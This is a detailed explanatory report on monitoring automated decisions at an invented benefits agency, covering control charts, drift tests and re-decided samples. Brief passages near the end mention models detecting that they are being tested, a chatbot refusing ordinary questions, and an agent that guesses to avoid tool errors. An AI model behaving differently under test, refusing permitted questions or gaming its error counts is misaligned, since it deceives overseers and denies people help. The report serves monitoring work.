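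Randomising fewer decisions reduces losses. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomising 8% of decisions lowered the average score by about half a percent, though the study did not measure the full effect on cash. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests offering a smaller loan, which limits the loss but provides weaker evidence, because someone who can repay $50 may not be able to repay $500.

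**Comparing decision-makers.** *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) tests a model by using differences in how leniently people decide. Suppose one loan officer approves 80% of applicants and another approves 60%. An analyst takes the lenient officer's approvals, whose outcomes are known, and has the model reject the riskiest until 60% of that officer's applicants remain. The analyst then compares defaults in this group with defaults among the stricter officer's borrowers. The test requires no extra loans, but the two officers must have had similar applicants, and it cannot show how people refused by even the lenient officer would have repaid.

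Another option is to randomise which officers receive the AI's advice, while a person still makes every decision. D'Amour explains that this can show whether the advice improves human decisions. The experiment can establish only a range for how well the software would perform if it decided alone.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants. They use an existing credit score to estimate how likely each applicant was to default, then average over many simulated sets of outcomes. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The method requires the lender to keep data on people it refused, which raises privacy problems.

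Fraud checks create the same difficulty, because investigators learn the truth only about claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers investigate some claims for what they can learn from them, not just the most suspicious ones. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does something similar with a model used to detect possible fraud in requests for benefit advances. According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), staff receive a mixture of high-risk and control-group cases. They see no risk rating and don't know that the model referred the case, so a high score cannot influence their judgement.

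The benefits agency does not need random approvals to measure wrongful refusals, because caseworkers can establish whether a refused person was eligible.

### The record of each decision

The agency can re-decide or trace a case only if it keeps the evidence. The American programme stores about 110 pieces of information on each sampled case, including the claimant's sex and race, the cause of any error and whether anyone appealed. It records 15 of them twice, before and after the investigation. The agency needs a shorter record for every decision:

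| What to keep | What it helps staff find out |
|---|---|
| Inputs, both as received and as the model used them | Whether the software misread or wrongly converted something |
| Versions of the model, prompt, rules and cut-off scores | Which change came before the errors |
| Documents the chatbot looked up | Whether the search or the answer was at fault |
| Output, confidence and the reason given to the claimant | What the software decided, and how sure it was |
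| Any change by staff, with their reason | Where people disagreed with the software |
| Final outcome, including appeals and corrections | Whether the decision was right |
| Group data, stored separately | Whether errors fall more heavily on some people |

Version records matter most when a fault affects only some cases. Suppose the agency releases its faulty update to a tenth of claims. Total refusals rise from 400 to 406 a day, and the excess takes about 80 days to reach three standard deviations. If every record includes the version, analysts can examine just the 200 claims a day that the new version decides. Refusals there rise from 40 to 46 a day, and the excess reaches three standard deviations in eight days. The agency would then have 368 refusals to recheck, instead of about 32,500 after 80 days without version records.

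The version record has to cover more than the model. In April 2026, a prompt change telling Claude Code to write shorter answers made it worse. A provider can also change a model without telling the deployer. *Evaluation Blindness* describes developers noticing in March 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had begun following instructions differently about a week earlier. There had been no announcement or alert. If the model's name stays the same, the deployer's version record will not show such a change. Running a fixed set of invented claims every day and saving the answers can help detect it.

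Staff also need to record why they override the software. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that analysts can correct for selective labels more easily when they know the full approval policy and every change to it. The correction becomes less reliable if loan officers reject people for reasons missing from the data.

Participants in NIST's workshops said logging was difficult across distributed infrastructure, where each component keeps its own records. At the benefits agency, one system might read the payslip, another score the claim and a third send the letter. If all three attach the same reference number to their log entries, an investigator can reconstruct the sequence.

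Detailed records make errors easier to trace but expose more about the people in them. Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data that organisations can't legally share without consent. Even with names removed, times and details of activity can help someone identify a user. The agency can reduce the risk by limiting who can open full records, giving most analysts only totals, and setting a deletion date. It should keep each record until the claimant can no longer challenge the decision and its outcome is known.

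Group data are especially sensitive, but without them the agency can't compare error rates between groups. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP had found bias by characteristics such as age but could not test for bias by race or gender because of how its data systems were designed. Schofield, DWP's permanent secretary, wrote to Parliament that the department was adding characteristics that claimants disclosed voluntarily. People who answer such questions may differ from those who don't, so the agency should report how many answered. Before launch, its lawyers need to settle which group data it may collect and who may use them.

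### Setting a baseline

In a shadow run, new software decides real cases alongside the existing process, but its decisions have no effect. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. Taylor Fry recommended something similar for Australia's aged-care tool.

Suppose the benefits agency runs its software in shadow for four weeks, or 56,000 claims, while caseworkers make the real decisions. The daily figures give a normal refusal rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Senior caseworkers then re-decide 400 of the software's refusals, chosen at random, without seeing the original answers. If 40 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10% of refusals, give or take about three points. They should check a sample of the caseworkers' refusals in the same way, so the agency knows whether the software is an improvement.

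A small sample gives an imprecise baseline. In an example report from the US Department of Labor, a review of 128 denials gives an estimated improper denial rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. An agency with that baseline could not tell whether a later rate of 15% reflected a real increase.

Reviewing only the claims on which the software and caseworkers disagree would take less work, but it would miss the mistakes they both make. There may be many of these if the software learned from caseworkers' past decisions.

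Four weeks also cannot show seasonal changes or how claimants react to the software's decisions. The agency will have to update its baseline, and should re-decide a fresh sample each time to avoid accepting a slowly growing fault as normal.

### Choosing a tolerated error rate

A baseline shows how often errors happen, but the agency still has to decide how many it will accept. Common practice is a poor guide because existing error rates can be high. NELP reports that in 2020, 10% to 18% of unemployment denials nationally were improper, depending on the type of denial, and that the rate reached 45% for one type in New Mexico.

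The US food-aid programme SNAP sets limits by the kind and size of error. For fiscal 2026, the US agriculture department (USDA) leaves payment errors of $58 or less out of states' error rates unless the household was ineligible, but states must still report them. Congress set the threshold for payment errors at 6%, and the national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026). In *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report*, written for state employees, Kozlowski (2026) gives New Mexico's goals as 6% for payment errors and 1% for "negative" errors, which are errors in refusing or stopping benefits. The two goals are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of money and the second a share of cases.

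*Evaluation Blindness* proposes a single scale for errors, on which a critical failure counts as three, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as a half. The weighted total per 1,000 requests may be at most one for systems that make decisions such as granting credit, five for customer-facing systems and 20 for internal tools. The benefits agency normally makes 40 wrongful refusals a day, or 20 per 1,000 decisions. If each counted as high-severity, the weighted total would be 40 per 1,000, which is 40 times the strictest limit.

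This scale counts only the failures an organisation has observed, so an organisation that looks less carefully gets a better score. The agency should instead apply its limits to rates estimated from random samples. It might investigate when wrongful refusals exceed 2.5% of decisions and suspend the software at 4%, then lower both limits as the system improves. It should correct every error it finds, even when the rate is within the limit.

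### The agency's monitoring plan on one page

The baselines and limits below are invented.

| Error | Measure | Ground truth, and when it arrives | Proxy, and how it can mislead | Baseline | Investigate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | Share of all decisions | Caseworkers re-decide a random sample; two weeks | Daily refusal rate; opposite errors can cancel out | 2% | 2.5% |
| Wrong amount | Share of payments | Staff recalculate a sample from employers' records; six weeks | Average payment; it also rises with the benefit rate | 3% | 4% |
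| Late decision | Share of claims | Dates in the record; 14 days | Number of claims waiting; a few very old ones can go unnoticed | 1% | 2% |
| Wrongly abandoned claim | Share of claims started | Staff phone a random sample; four weeks | Share of forms left unfinished; some people find work | 1% | 1.5% |
| False chatbot answer | Share of answers | Staff check a sample against the rules; same day | User ratings; people may like a wrong answer | 0.5% | 1% |
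| Unequal error | Highest group rate ÷ overall rate | The re-decided refusals, pooled over three months | Refusal rate by group; eligibility may differ | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Below the table, the page should list the person responsible for each row, the next review date and how long the agency keeps its records. It should also state that every release must have a new version number.

Before approving the plan, staff can test it on the faulty update. The refusal rate would rise to about 23% on the first day. Two weeks later, the re-decided sample would show that about 5% of decisions were wrongful refusals, which is above the level for suspension. If the update had also wrongly paid 60 people a day, the refusal rate would have stayed at 20% and only the sample would have revealed the fault. The agency should therefore keep paying for the sample even when the daily figures look normal.

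## Automated alarms and what they miss

The benefits agency's plan sets a baseline and a limit for each kind of error, and software can compare the daily figures with both. An automated alarm is fast when it tracks data the agency has immediately, such as the number of refusals, claimants' recorded incomes or the model's confidence, but none of these shows whether a decision was right. The alarms also differ in which changes they detect, and several would miss the agency's faulty update.

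### Control charts

A control chart for a share, known as a p-chart, usually has its limits at:

**average share ± 3 × √(average share × (1 − average share) ÷ decisions per day)**

For a 20% refusal rate and 2,000 decisions a day, the limits are 17.3% and 22.7%, or 346 and 454 refusals. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 18 from chance alone. The faulty update adds 60 refusals, more than three standard deviations, which brings a typical day to 460. The chart has about a 63% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

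The formula assumes claims are independent and equally likely to fail. In practice, one employer may send a hundred faulty payslips in one day, or students may all apply in the same week. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* warns that with very large samples, a p-chart's limits can be so close together that too many ordinary points look like faults. If the agency's daily refusals really had a standard deviation of 40, the p-chart would raise a false alarm every five or six days.

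The agency can avoid this by estimating the variation from its own past figures:

**standard deviation = average change from one day to the next ÷ 1.128**

If refusals typically change by 45 from one day to the next, the standard deviation is 40. When the number of cases varies a lot, the limits should vary with it. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, describe a clinic for children with diabetes where the average blood-sugar measure in April 2020 was above the upper limit of an ordinary chart. Far fewer children than usual came in that month because of Denmark's first COVID-19 lockdown, and the average of a small group varies more. The April average was within limits that allowed for this. Anhøj and colleagues also advise basing limits on at least 20 to 25 points.

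With a standard deviation of 40, however, the agency's upper limit rises to 520 refusals, so a day with 460 does not trigger an alarm. The chart would take 15 days on average to detect the faulty update, which by then would have caused about 900 extra wrongful refusals.

### CUSUM charts for small, lasting shifts

An ordinary chart evaluates each day separately, so it doesn't account for refusals having been a little high all week. The faulty update adds 240 refusals over four days. Random highs and lows partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of a four-day total is only 80, and the excess reaches three standard deviations.

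The agency doesn't know in advance which four days to add up. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by keeping a running total of the excess and never letting it fall below zero:

**today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + today's refusals − 420)**

The 420 is the normal 400 plus an allowance of 20, half a standard deviation. The usual allowance is half the rise that the agency most wants to catch, so this chart is tuned to a rise of 40. An alarm sounds when the sum passes 160, or four standard deviations. In this invented week, the update goes live on Thursday:

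| Day | Refusals | Refusals − 420 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 390 | −30 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 430 | 10 | 10 |
| Wednesday | 405 | −15 | 0 |
| Thursday | 470 | 50 | 50 |
| Friday | 440 | 20 | 70 |
| Saturday | 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Sunday | 455 | 35 | 185, alarm |

No single day came near 520. According to tables published by the statistics software company SAS, a CUSUM with these settings takes 4.75 days on average to catch a rise of 1.5 standard deviations and gives a false alarm about once every 335 days.

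Another option is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which blends each day's figure with the previous average. If today's figure gets a weight of 0.4, the previous average gets 0.6, so older days gradually lose influence. The next table converts figures from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* into the agency's terms. It assumes that the standard deviation is 20 refusals, that alarms are set for falls as well as rises, and that the CUSUM limit is five standard deviations.

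| Extra refusals a day | Ordinary chart | CUSUM | EWMA with weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (days between false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 10 | 155 days | 38 days | 58 days |
| 20 | 44 days | 10 days | 13 days |
| 40 | 6.3 days | 4.0 days | 3.4 days |
| 60 | 2.0 days | 2.6 days | 2.0 days |

If refusals rose by 20 a day, using the CUSUM instead of the ordinary chart would spare about 670 people a wrongful refusal. The CUSUM is slightly slower to detect large jumps, so many factories run both. An agency that wants only one chart could reasonably choose the EWMA, which in this table detects every rise at least as fast as the ordinary chart and has the same rate of false alarms.

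### Tests for changes in the claims

Charts of refusals track the system's outputs, while drift tests usually compare its recent inputs with a reference sample from when the system worked properly.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one numerical fact, such as income. For every possible income, it compares the share of claimants below that level in the two samples, and takes the largest gap. With *n* recent cases and *m* reference cases, the gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds roughly:

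**1.36 × √(1 ÷ n + 1 ÷ m)**

The agency has 56,000 reference claims from its four-week shadow run and gets 2,000 new ones a day, so the limit is 3.1 percentage points. Suppose 40% of claimants normally earn less than $1,000 a month. Then a data feed starts recording weekly pay as monthly pay for some claimants, and the recorded share rises to 45%. The test would probably catch this on the first day, before anyone had checked a decision.

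If the agency tested a month of claims at a time, the limit would drop to 0.8 points. The test would then detect very small changes in who applies, most of which would not matter. A significant result means only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The population stability index (PSI), common in lending, measures the size of a change instead. Analysts divide cases into bins, such as ten income bands, and add up the following for every bin:

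**(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)**

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm. By custom, a total below 0.1 means no important change, and some teams wait for 0.2. The same formula works for outcomes. For the agency's refusals and approvals, the faulty update gives:

(0.23 − 0.20) × ln(0.23 ÷ 0.20) + (0.77 − 0.80) × ln(0.77 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.005

A PSI of 0.005 is about a twentieth of the lower threshold, 0.1. Refusals would have to rise from 20% to about 34%, or 280 extra people a day, to reach that threshold. Yet 0.005 is around ten times the value that chance alone would produce with so many claims, so it is evidence of a fault, even though it is too low to trigger an alarm at the customary threshold.

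The same thresholds are too sensitive for small samples. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about nine divided by the number of new cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data in which nothing had changed. With a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on none with 300. An agency that uses the PSI should therefore base its threshold on the PSI values from its own normal days.

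### Estimating accuracy without fresh answers

Drift tests show that claims have changed, but not how many more errors to expect. Importance weighting is one way to estimate this. It starts with old cases whose right answers are known and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common.

Suppose that 10% of the agency's claimants have several jobs, and that the software wrongly refuses 6.5% of them and 1.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is 2%. If a wave of layoffs raises the share with several jobs to 40%, each old case of that kind counts four times as much as before, and the estimate becomes:

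0.4 × 6.5% + 0.6 × 1.5% = 3.5%

This exceeds the agency's 2.5% limit for starting an investigation, and nobody has had to re-decide a new claim. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods commonly assume that the mix of cases has changed but the relation between a case's features and its right answer has not. If a new law makes more people eligible, that relation changes and the estimate will be wrong. The estimate would also stay at 2% after the faulty update, because the old cases record how the old software performed.

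Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, but these estimates can also go wrong when the mix of outputs changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that a confidence-based estimate was more sensitive to such changes than an alternative that compares the model's outputs with the mix of correct answers in its training data. Most of the alternative's estimates were within ten percentage points of the true error rate. That level of accuracy may be useful for radar, but it is too coarse to reveal a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 5%.

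### Tests that stay valid when staff check them every day

Caseworkers who decide refused cases again provide direct evidence of errors. Automated tests, by contrast, can raise alarms when nothing is wrong. If 30 independent daily tests each use the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%.

The betting test that Dai and colleagues applied to complaints avoids this and also works for re-decided cases. The agency bets that more than 10% of its refusals are wrong. With the bet size fixed at 1.3, each wrong refusal multiplies the imaginary stake by 2.17 and each right one multiplies it by 0.87. If the stake starts at 1 and the alarm sounds at 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

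After the faulty update, about 22% of refusals are wrong, so the stake would reach 20 after roughly 50 re-decided cases. At 20 cases a day, that takes about three days, plus the two weeks caseworkers need to establish the right answers. Because of this kind of delay, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes accuracy-based alarms as more suitable for scheduled audits than for real-time monitoring.

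The test detects a fault more slowly if it has already run for a long time. While the system works properly, the stake shrinks, typically to less than a trillionth within a month. It would then take about 27 days of faulty cases, instead of three, for the stake to reach 20. The agency can restart the test with every software release, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. A CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum cannot fall below zero, but it is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

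Combining checked cases with substitute answers that are easier to obtain can speed up detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that this was more accurate and faster than existing methods that used only checked cases or none. The tests included a language model whose answers were graded by another model. Methods with no checked cases can also limit false alarms, but only under assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

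### A fault that leaves the refusal rate unchanged

The table compares the faulty update with one that wrongly refuses 60 more people a day and wrongly pays 60 others, leaving total refusals at 400.

| Alarm | What it needs | 60 extra refusals a day | Same total, but 60 more are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart of refusals | 20 to 25 days of counts | 1 to 2 days, or 15 if the standard deviation is 40 | No alarm |
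| CUSUM of refusals | The same | About 5 days if the standard deviation is 40 | No alarm |
| PSI of refusals, threshold 0.1 | Past shares | No alarm | No alarm |
| KS test of incomes | Past claims | No alarm | No alarm |
| Importance weighting | Past claims with known answers | No alarm | No alarm |
| Betting test on re-decided refusals | New claims with known answers | About 17 days | About 16 days |

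Only the re-decided cases reveal the second fault, and tighter limits on the other alarms would not help.

Splitting the figures by group may help. Suppose 200 of each day's claims come from people with irregular earnings, and the software normally refuses 40 of them. If all 60 new wrongful refusals fall on this group and the wrongful payments go to others, the group's daily refusals rise from 40 to 100. The standard deviation from chance alone is less than six, so the rise would be visible on a chart on the first day. Splitting does not help if the errors are spread so that every group's total stays the same.

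### Hundreds of alarms at once

The agency might chart ten measures for each of 30 groups, which makes 300 charts. With limits at three standard deviations, each has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm on a normal day. Together they would produce about 0.8 false alarms a day, or nearly 300 a year. KS tests at the 5% level would produce 15 false alarms a day.

Large companies run many more monitors. Srinivas, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services*, counted 30,920 on 791 Microsoft services, an average of 39 per service. They write that setting thresholds is usually more of an art than an exact science. If each monitor ran only once a day with a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, Microsoft would still get about 83 false alarms a day.

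The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To limit false alarms to about one a year across all 300 charts, the agency would have to widen each limit from 3 to 4.4 standard deviations. Wider limits also slow the detection of real faults. If a fault added 20 refusals a day in the group with irregular earnings, the average time to detect it would rise from about 1.5 days to about five.

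Even published work can contain errors in this correction. Singh tested 14 features at a threshold of about 0.007 and should have used 0.05 divided by 14, or about 0.0036. Singh writes in the text that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables show the same counts with and without it.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict when several charts change together. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised, for example to 10%. Analysts calculate a p-value for each chart, which is the probability of a deviation at least that large if nothing is wrong. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and look for the last one that satisfies:

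**p-value ≤ 10% × rank ÷ number of tests**

That chart and all those ranked above it raise alarms. With 300 tests, if a fault affects only one chart, that chart needs a p-value of 0.00033 or less to raise an alarm, the same as under Bonferroni at 10%. But if a fault affects 12 charts, all 12 raise alarms as long as none has a p-value above 0.004. The method therefore suits faults that disturb many measures at once, such as a broken data feed. On days when nothing is wrong, the chance of a false alarm is still up to 10%, so the agency could get one every ten days.

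The agency can also wait for confirmation before raising an alarm. If a chart has to pass three standard deviations one day and two the next, in the same direction, the 300 charts produce about one false alarm every 54 days. Waiting delays alarms by at least a day, and it doesn't prevent a false alarm when a harmless cause, such as a public holiday, lasts for both days. For important totals, such as overall refusals, the agency should keep a separate alarm that alerts someone immediately, and use the stricter rules for the other charts.

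### Whether drift alarms track lost accuracy

A drift alarm can be correct but useless if the change it detects does no harm. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. The drift alarm, which used both the images and the model's outputs, detected the first wave after a delay. But the model's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than one without it, barely changed.

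The alarm's sensitivity also depended heavily on the number of images. When the researchers increased the share of men among the patients, samples of 4,000 images produced a significant result once the increase reached 40%, but samples of 500 never did. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

A more recent experiment shows how drift can occur without harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers that two X-ray models compute from an image, choosing changes that have no effect on the result of each model's final layer. The models' outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. An alarm on the internal numbers detected all six harmless changes, while an alarm on the outputs detected none.

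The team also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring or rotating them. The internal alarm fired in 97% of the resulting tests and the output alarm in 52%. To see which signals predicted harm, the researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Neither internal signal predicted the rise in this score better than guessing the average rise. The best output signal cut the typical prediction error by more than half, from 0.0148 to 0.0068.

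Output alarms are not always better. When Badea and colleagues measured harm by AUROC instead, an internal signal predicted it best. Both models also failed the team's own minimum standard for accuracy, although two other models that passed a separate quality check gave the same result for harmless changes.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud detection model over four later periods. The transaction features drifted, but the model's performance showed no statistically significant drop.

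Other studies have found that drift and lost accuracy go together. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test a model that predicts death within two weeks. The model's predictions were worse under the shifts that their alarm detected. For example, when one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. However, the researchers had chosen shifts that were likely to be harmful, so the study cannot show how often an alarm in everyday use would indicate real harm. The alarm also did not respond when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks blood for signs of heart damage.

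*The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports an even closer match. Its researchers added random noise to 26 models that turn sentences into numbers, and three measures of drift correlated at about 0.93 with the loss of accuracy. But noise that damages a model step by step will raise both drift and errors, so a high correlation is unsurprising, and this is a much easier test than a change in who applies for benefits.

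False drift alarms can also cause errors if they trigger automatic changes. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, simulated streams of 1,000 cases with one sudden change and reset the model at every alarm. More false alarms were associated with significantly higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with lower error in only two. Detection clearly helped when the change was severe, but when it was mild, a model that kept learning without any alarm did about as well or better. The simulations may overstate the value of detection, because Vaquet and Hinder cite earlier work in which drift in real datasets raised models' losses only slightly.

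On this evidence, the agency should not let a drift alarm retrain or reset its software automatically. The alarm is more useful as a reason to decide some recent claims again, especially those from the groups that changed. Kore and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals where right answers are expensive to obtain run a full evaluation when drift suggests that the old one may no longer hold.

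### Language models and agents

A chatbot's answers are harder to chart than refusals because they have no fixed set of outcomes. Software can still check each answer against simple rules. At the benefits agency, it could check that every payment rate in an answer matches the current rate table, that links lead to existing forms, and that the answer is in the language of the question. The language check could have caught the Thai characters that appeared in some of Claude's English answers in 2025. The agency can then chart the share of answers that break each rule.

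Rule checks cannot catch a well-formed answer that is wrong in a way the rules don't cover. For example, a chatbot may quote the right benefit rate to someone who doesn't qualify for the benefit. AI graders can judge such answers, but they also make mistakes.

**Fixed test prompts.** The agency can also send the same questions or invented claims to the live system every day and compare the results with known answers. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the results must come from the system or from chance. The faulty update affects 3% of decisions, so if the test claims resemble real ones, a set of 200 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one that the update gets wrong. Checking each decision against the right answer would also catch the fault that leaves total refusals unchanged.

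The test claims have to pass through the same data feeds, servers and prompts as real claims, with a safeguard to prevent payments. A test of the model alone would miss a payslip reader that had stopped working. Because the test claims are fixed, they cannot reveal changes in who applies, and staff have to update the expected answers whenever the law changes.

Rao and colleagues note that AI outputs can differ even when the inputs are the same, so the agency should ask a language model each question several times. Suppose it asks 100 questions five times a day and normally gets 450 right answers out of 500. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation is about 6.7. A drop from 90% to 87% means 15 fewer right answers a day, which a CUSUM would catch in three or four days. Rao and colleagues also mention that some models have detected when they were being tested. This raises the suspicion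 that they behave differently in tests, so the questions should look like real users' questions.

Short tests can miss faults that develop during a long conversation. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 61% in the first five turns of a dialogue to 8% in turns 81 to 100. Over the same turns, a score for the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a monitor tracking only stability would have shown a slight improvement. Much of the loss in accuracy came within the first 20 turns, before an alarm could establish what was normal for that conversation. The agency's test set should therefore include some long scripted conversations, with questions near the end whose answers the agency knows.

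**Tool errors and refusals.** An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as a database search. Each step leaves a record that software can count. Suppose the agency's agent looks up 2,000 employment records a day and 60 lookups normally fail. If a change to the database raises the number of failures to 100, the increase is more than five standard deviations, and a control chart would almost certainly catch it on the first day.

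A search can return an empty page and still be recorded as successful, so the agency should count empty results as well as errors. It should also count searches per claim, because tool errors fall to zero if the agent stops looking up records and guesses instead.

A rise in the rate of refusals to answer may mean the chatbot has begun to turn away ordinary questions, while a fall may mean it has started giving advice it should leave to a caseworker. The chart of refusals therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and someone has to read a few conversations to find out why the rate changed.

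## Checking samples of real decisions

A fault that leaves total refusals unchanged does not show up in the benefits agency's charts. Caseworkers can still find it by picking decisions at random and deciding them again without seeing the software's answer. Every decision has the same chance of being picked, whether or not anyone complained about it, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share among all decisions, which neither complaints nor drift tests can do.

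### How many cases to check

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, each randomly chosen case has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right. The chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of at least one error in 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
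| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

A system may make errors even if a sample of its decisions contains none. If 3% of decisions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. That is 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

Finding one error tells the agency little, because 2% of its decisions are wrongful refusals even in normal times. It needs to know whether errors have become more common. Suppose caseworkers re-decide 100 decisions a day. They should find about two wrongful refusals a day normally, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and about five after the faulty update. The same calculation as for complaints shows how long the excess of three errors a day takes to reach three standard deviations:

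**days = 9 × 1.4² ÷ 3² ≈ 2**

The faulty system is expected to reach the limit in two days, but it may take longer. The limit for 200 cases is 10 errors, and the system has only about a 55% chance of producing that many. If the agency keeps adding cases and recalculating the limit, the chance that the error count is over it rises to about 79% after four days and 95% after a week. Small counts also don't follow a bell curve closely. A system working normally has a 0.7% chance of reaching 10 errors in 200 cases, about five times what the bell curve predicts. Caseworkers need two weeks to establish the right answers, which adds to all these detection times.

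Drawing all 100 cases from refusals would give the agency a much stronger signal for the same work. The expected number of errors then rises from 10 a day to about 22, which is beyond three standard deviations on the first day. But caseworkers would never see a wrongful payment, so the agency should also review some approvals.

### Blind review and reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers who can see the software's answer may go along with it, especially when a case is hard or they are in a hurry. If they did this in half of the cases where the software is wrong, they would report an error rate of 1% in normal times and 2.5% after the update, when the true rates are 2% and 5%. The agency's plan calls for an investigation above 2.5% and suspension at 4%, so the agency might not even investigate a fault serious enough to require suspension.

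The review file should leave out the decision letter, the model's score and any later appeal, because these can reveal the software's answer. The sample should mix approvals with refusals, or reviewers will know that the software refused everyone in it. The agency can measure how much reviewers defer to the software by showing them its answer in a random half of a trial batch. If they find clearly fewer errors in that half, they are deferring.

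Blind reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 80% of wrongful refusals but wrongly call 2% of the other decisions errors. On a normal day they would report 3.6 errors in 100 cases instead of two, and more than half of those would be their own mistakes. After the update they would report 5.9. Because the rise is smaller and the random variation is larger, the rise takes nearly six days, instead of two, to reach three standard deviations. Most of the delay comes from correct decisions that reviewers call errors, because there are so many correct decisions to misjudge. A second reviewer can remove many of these mistakes with little extra work by checking only the few cases a day that the first reviewer called wrong.

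### Small groups and rare errors

A random sample contains few cases from a small group. About 10% of the agency's claims come from people with irregular earnings, so a week's sample of 700 decisions includes only about 70 on their claims. If 6.6% of the decisions about this group are wrong, the error rate estimated from 70 cases has a margin of error of almost six percentage points.

Stratified sampling divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. Suppose the agency reviews 350 cases from people with irregular earnings and finds 23 errors, and reviews 350 others and finds five. The margin for the small group shrinks to 2.6 points. The raw total is 28 errors in 700 cases, or 4%, which would appear to justify suspending the software. But that figure gives the small group five times its real weight. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate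 by its share of all decisions:

0.1 × 6.6% + 0.9 × 1.4% ≈ 1.9%

The overall estimate is only slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample of 700, with a standard error of 0.59 points instead of 0.52.

Risk-weighted sampling more often selects cases that look likely to be wrong. To correct for this, each error found counts as one divided by that case's chance of selection. Suppose a score flags 100 of a day's 2,000 decisions as risky. Of these, 20 are wrong, and the other 1,900 decisions contain another 20 errors. If caseworkers review 50 decisions from each group, each error they find counts as two in the risky group and 38 in the other.

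On average, caseworkers find more than ten errors a day this way, compared with two in a simple random sample. But the estimate of the day's total is no more precise, because each error found among the low-risk cases adds 38 to the estimate. The standard deviation is about 28 errors with either method. Reviewing 17 risky cases and 83 others would reduce it to about 23. A sample designed to find errors to correct may therefore be poorly suited to measuring how common they are.

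Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a combination of strata and risk weights. On a model that reads handwritten digits and makes mistakes 1% of the time, 100 cases chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 900 random ones. The gains were much smaller elsewhere: the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling on a breast cancer dataset and 1.42 times as efficient on a credit default dataset. On the breast cancer dataset, risk weights without strata did slightly worse than random sampling because the risk score was poor.

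The most common risk score is the model's own uncertainty, which misses errors the model makes with high confidence. The faulty update, for example, might refuse eligible people with 99% confidence. The agency should therefore choose part of the sample purely at random, so that every decision has some chance of being checked.

### AI graders

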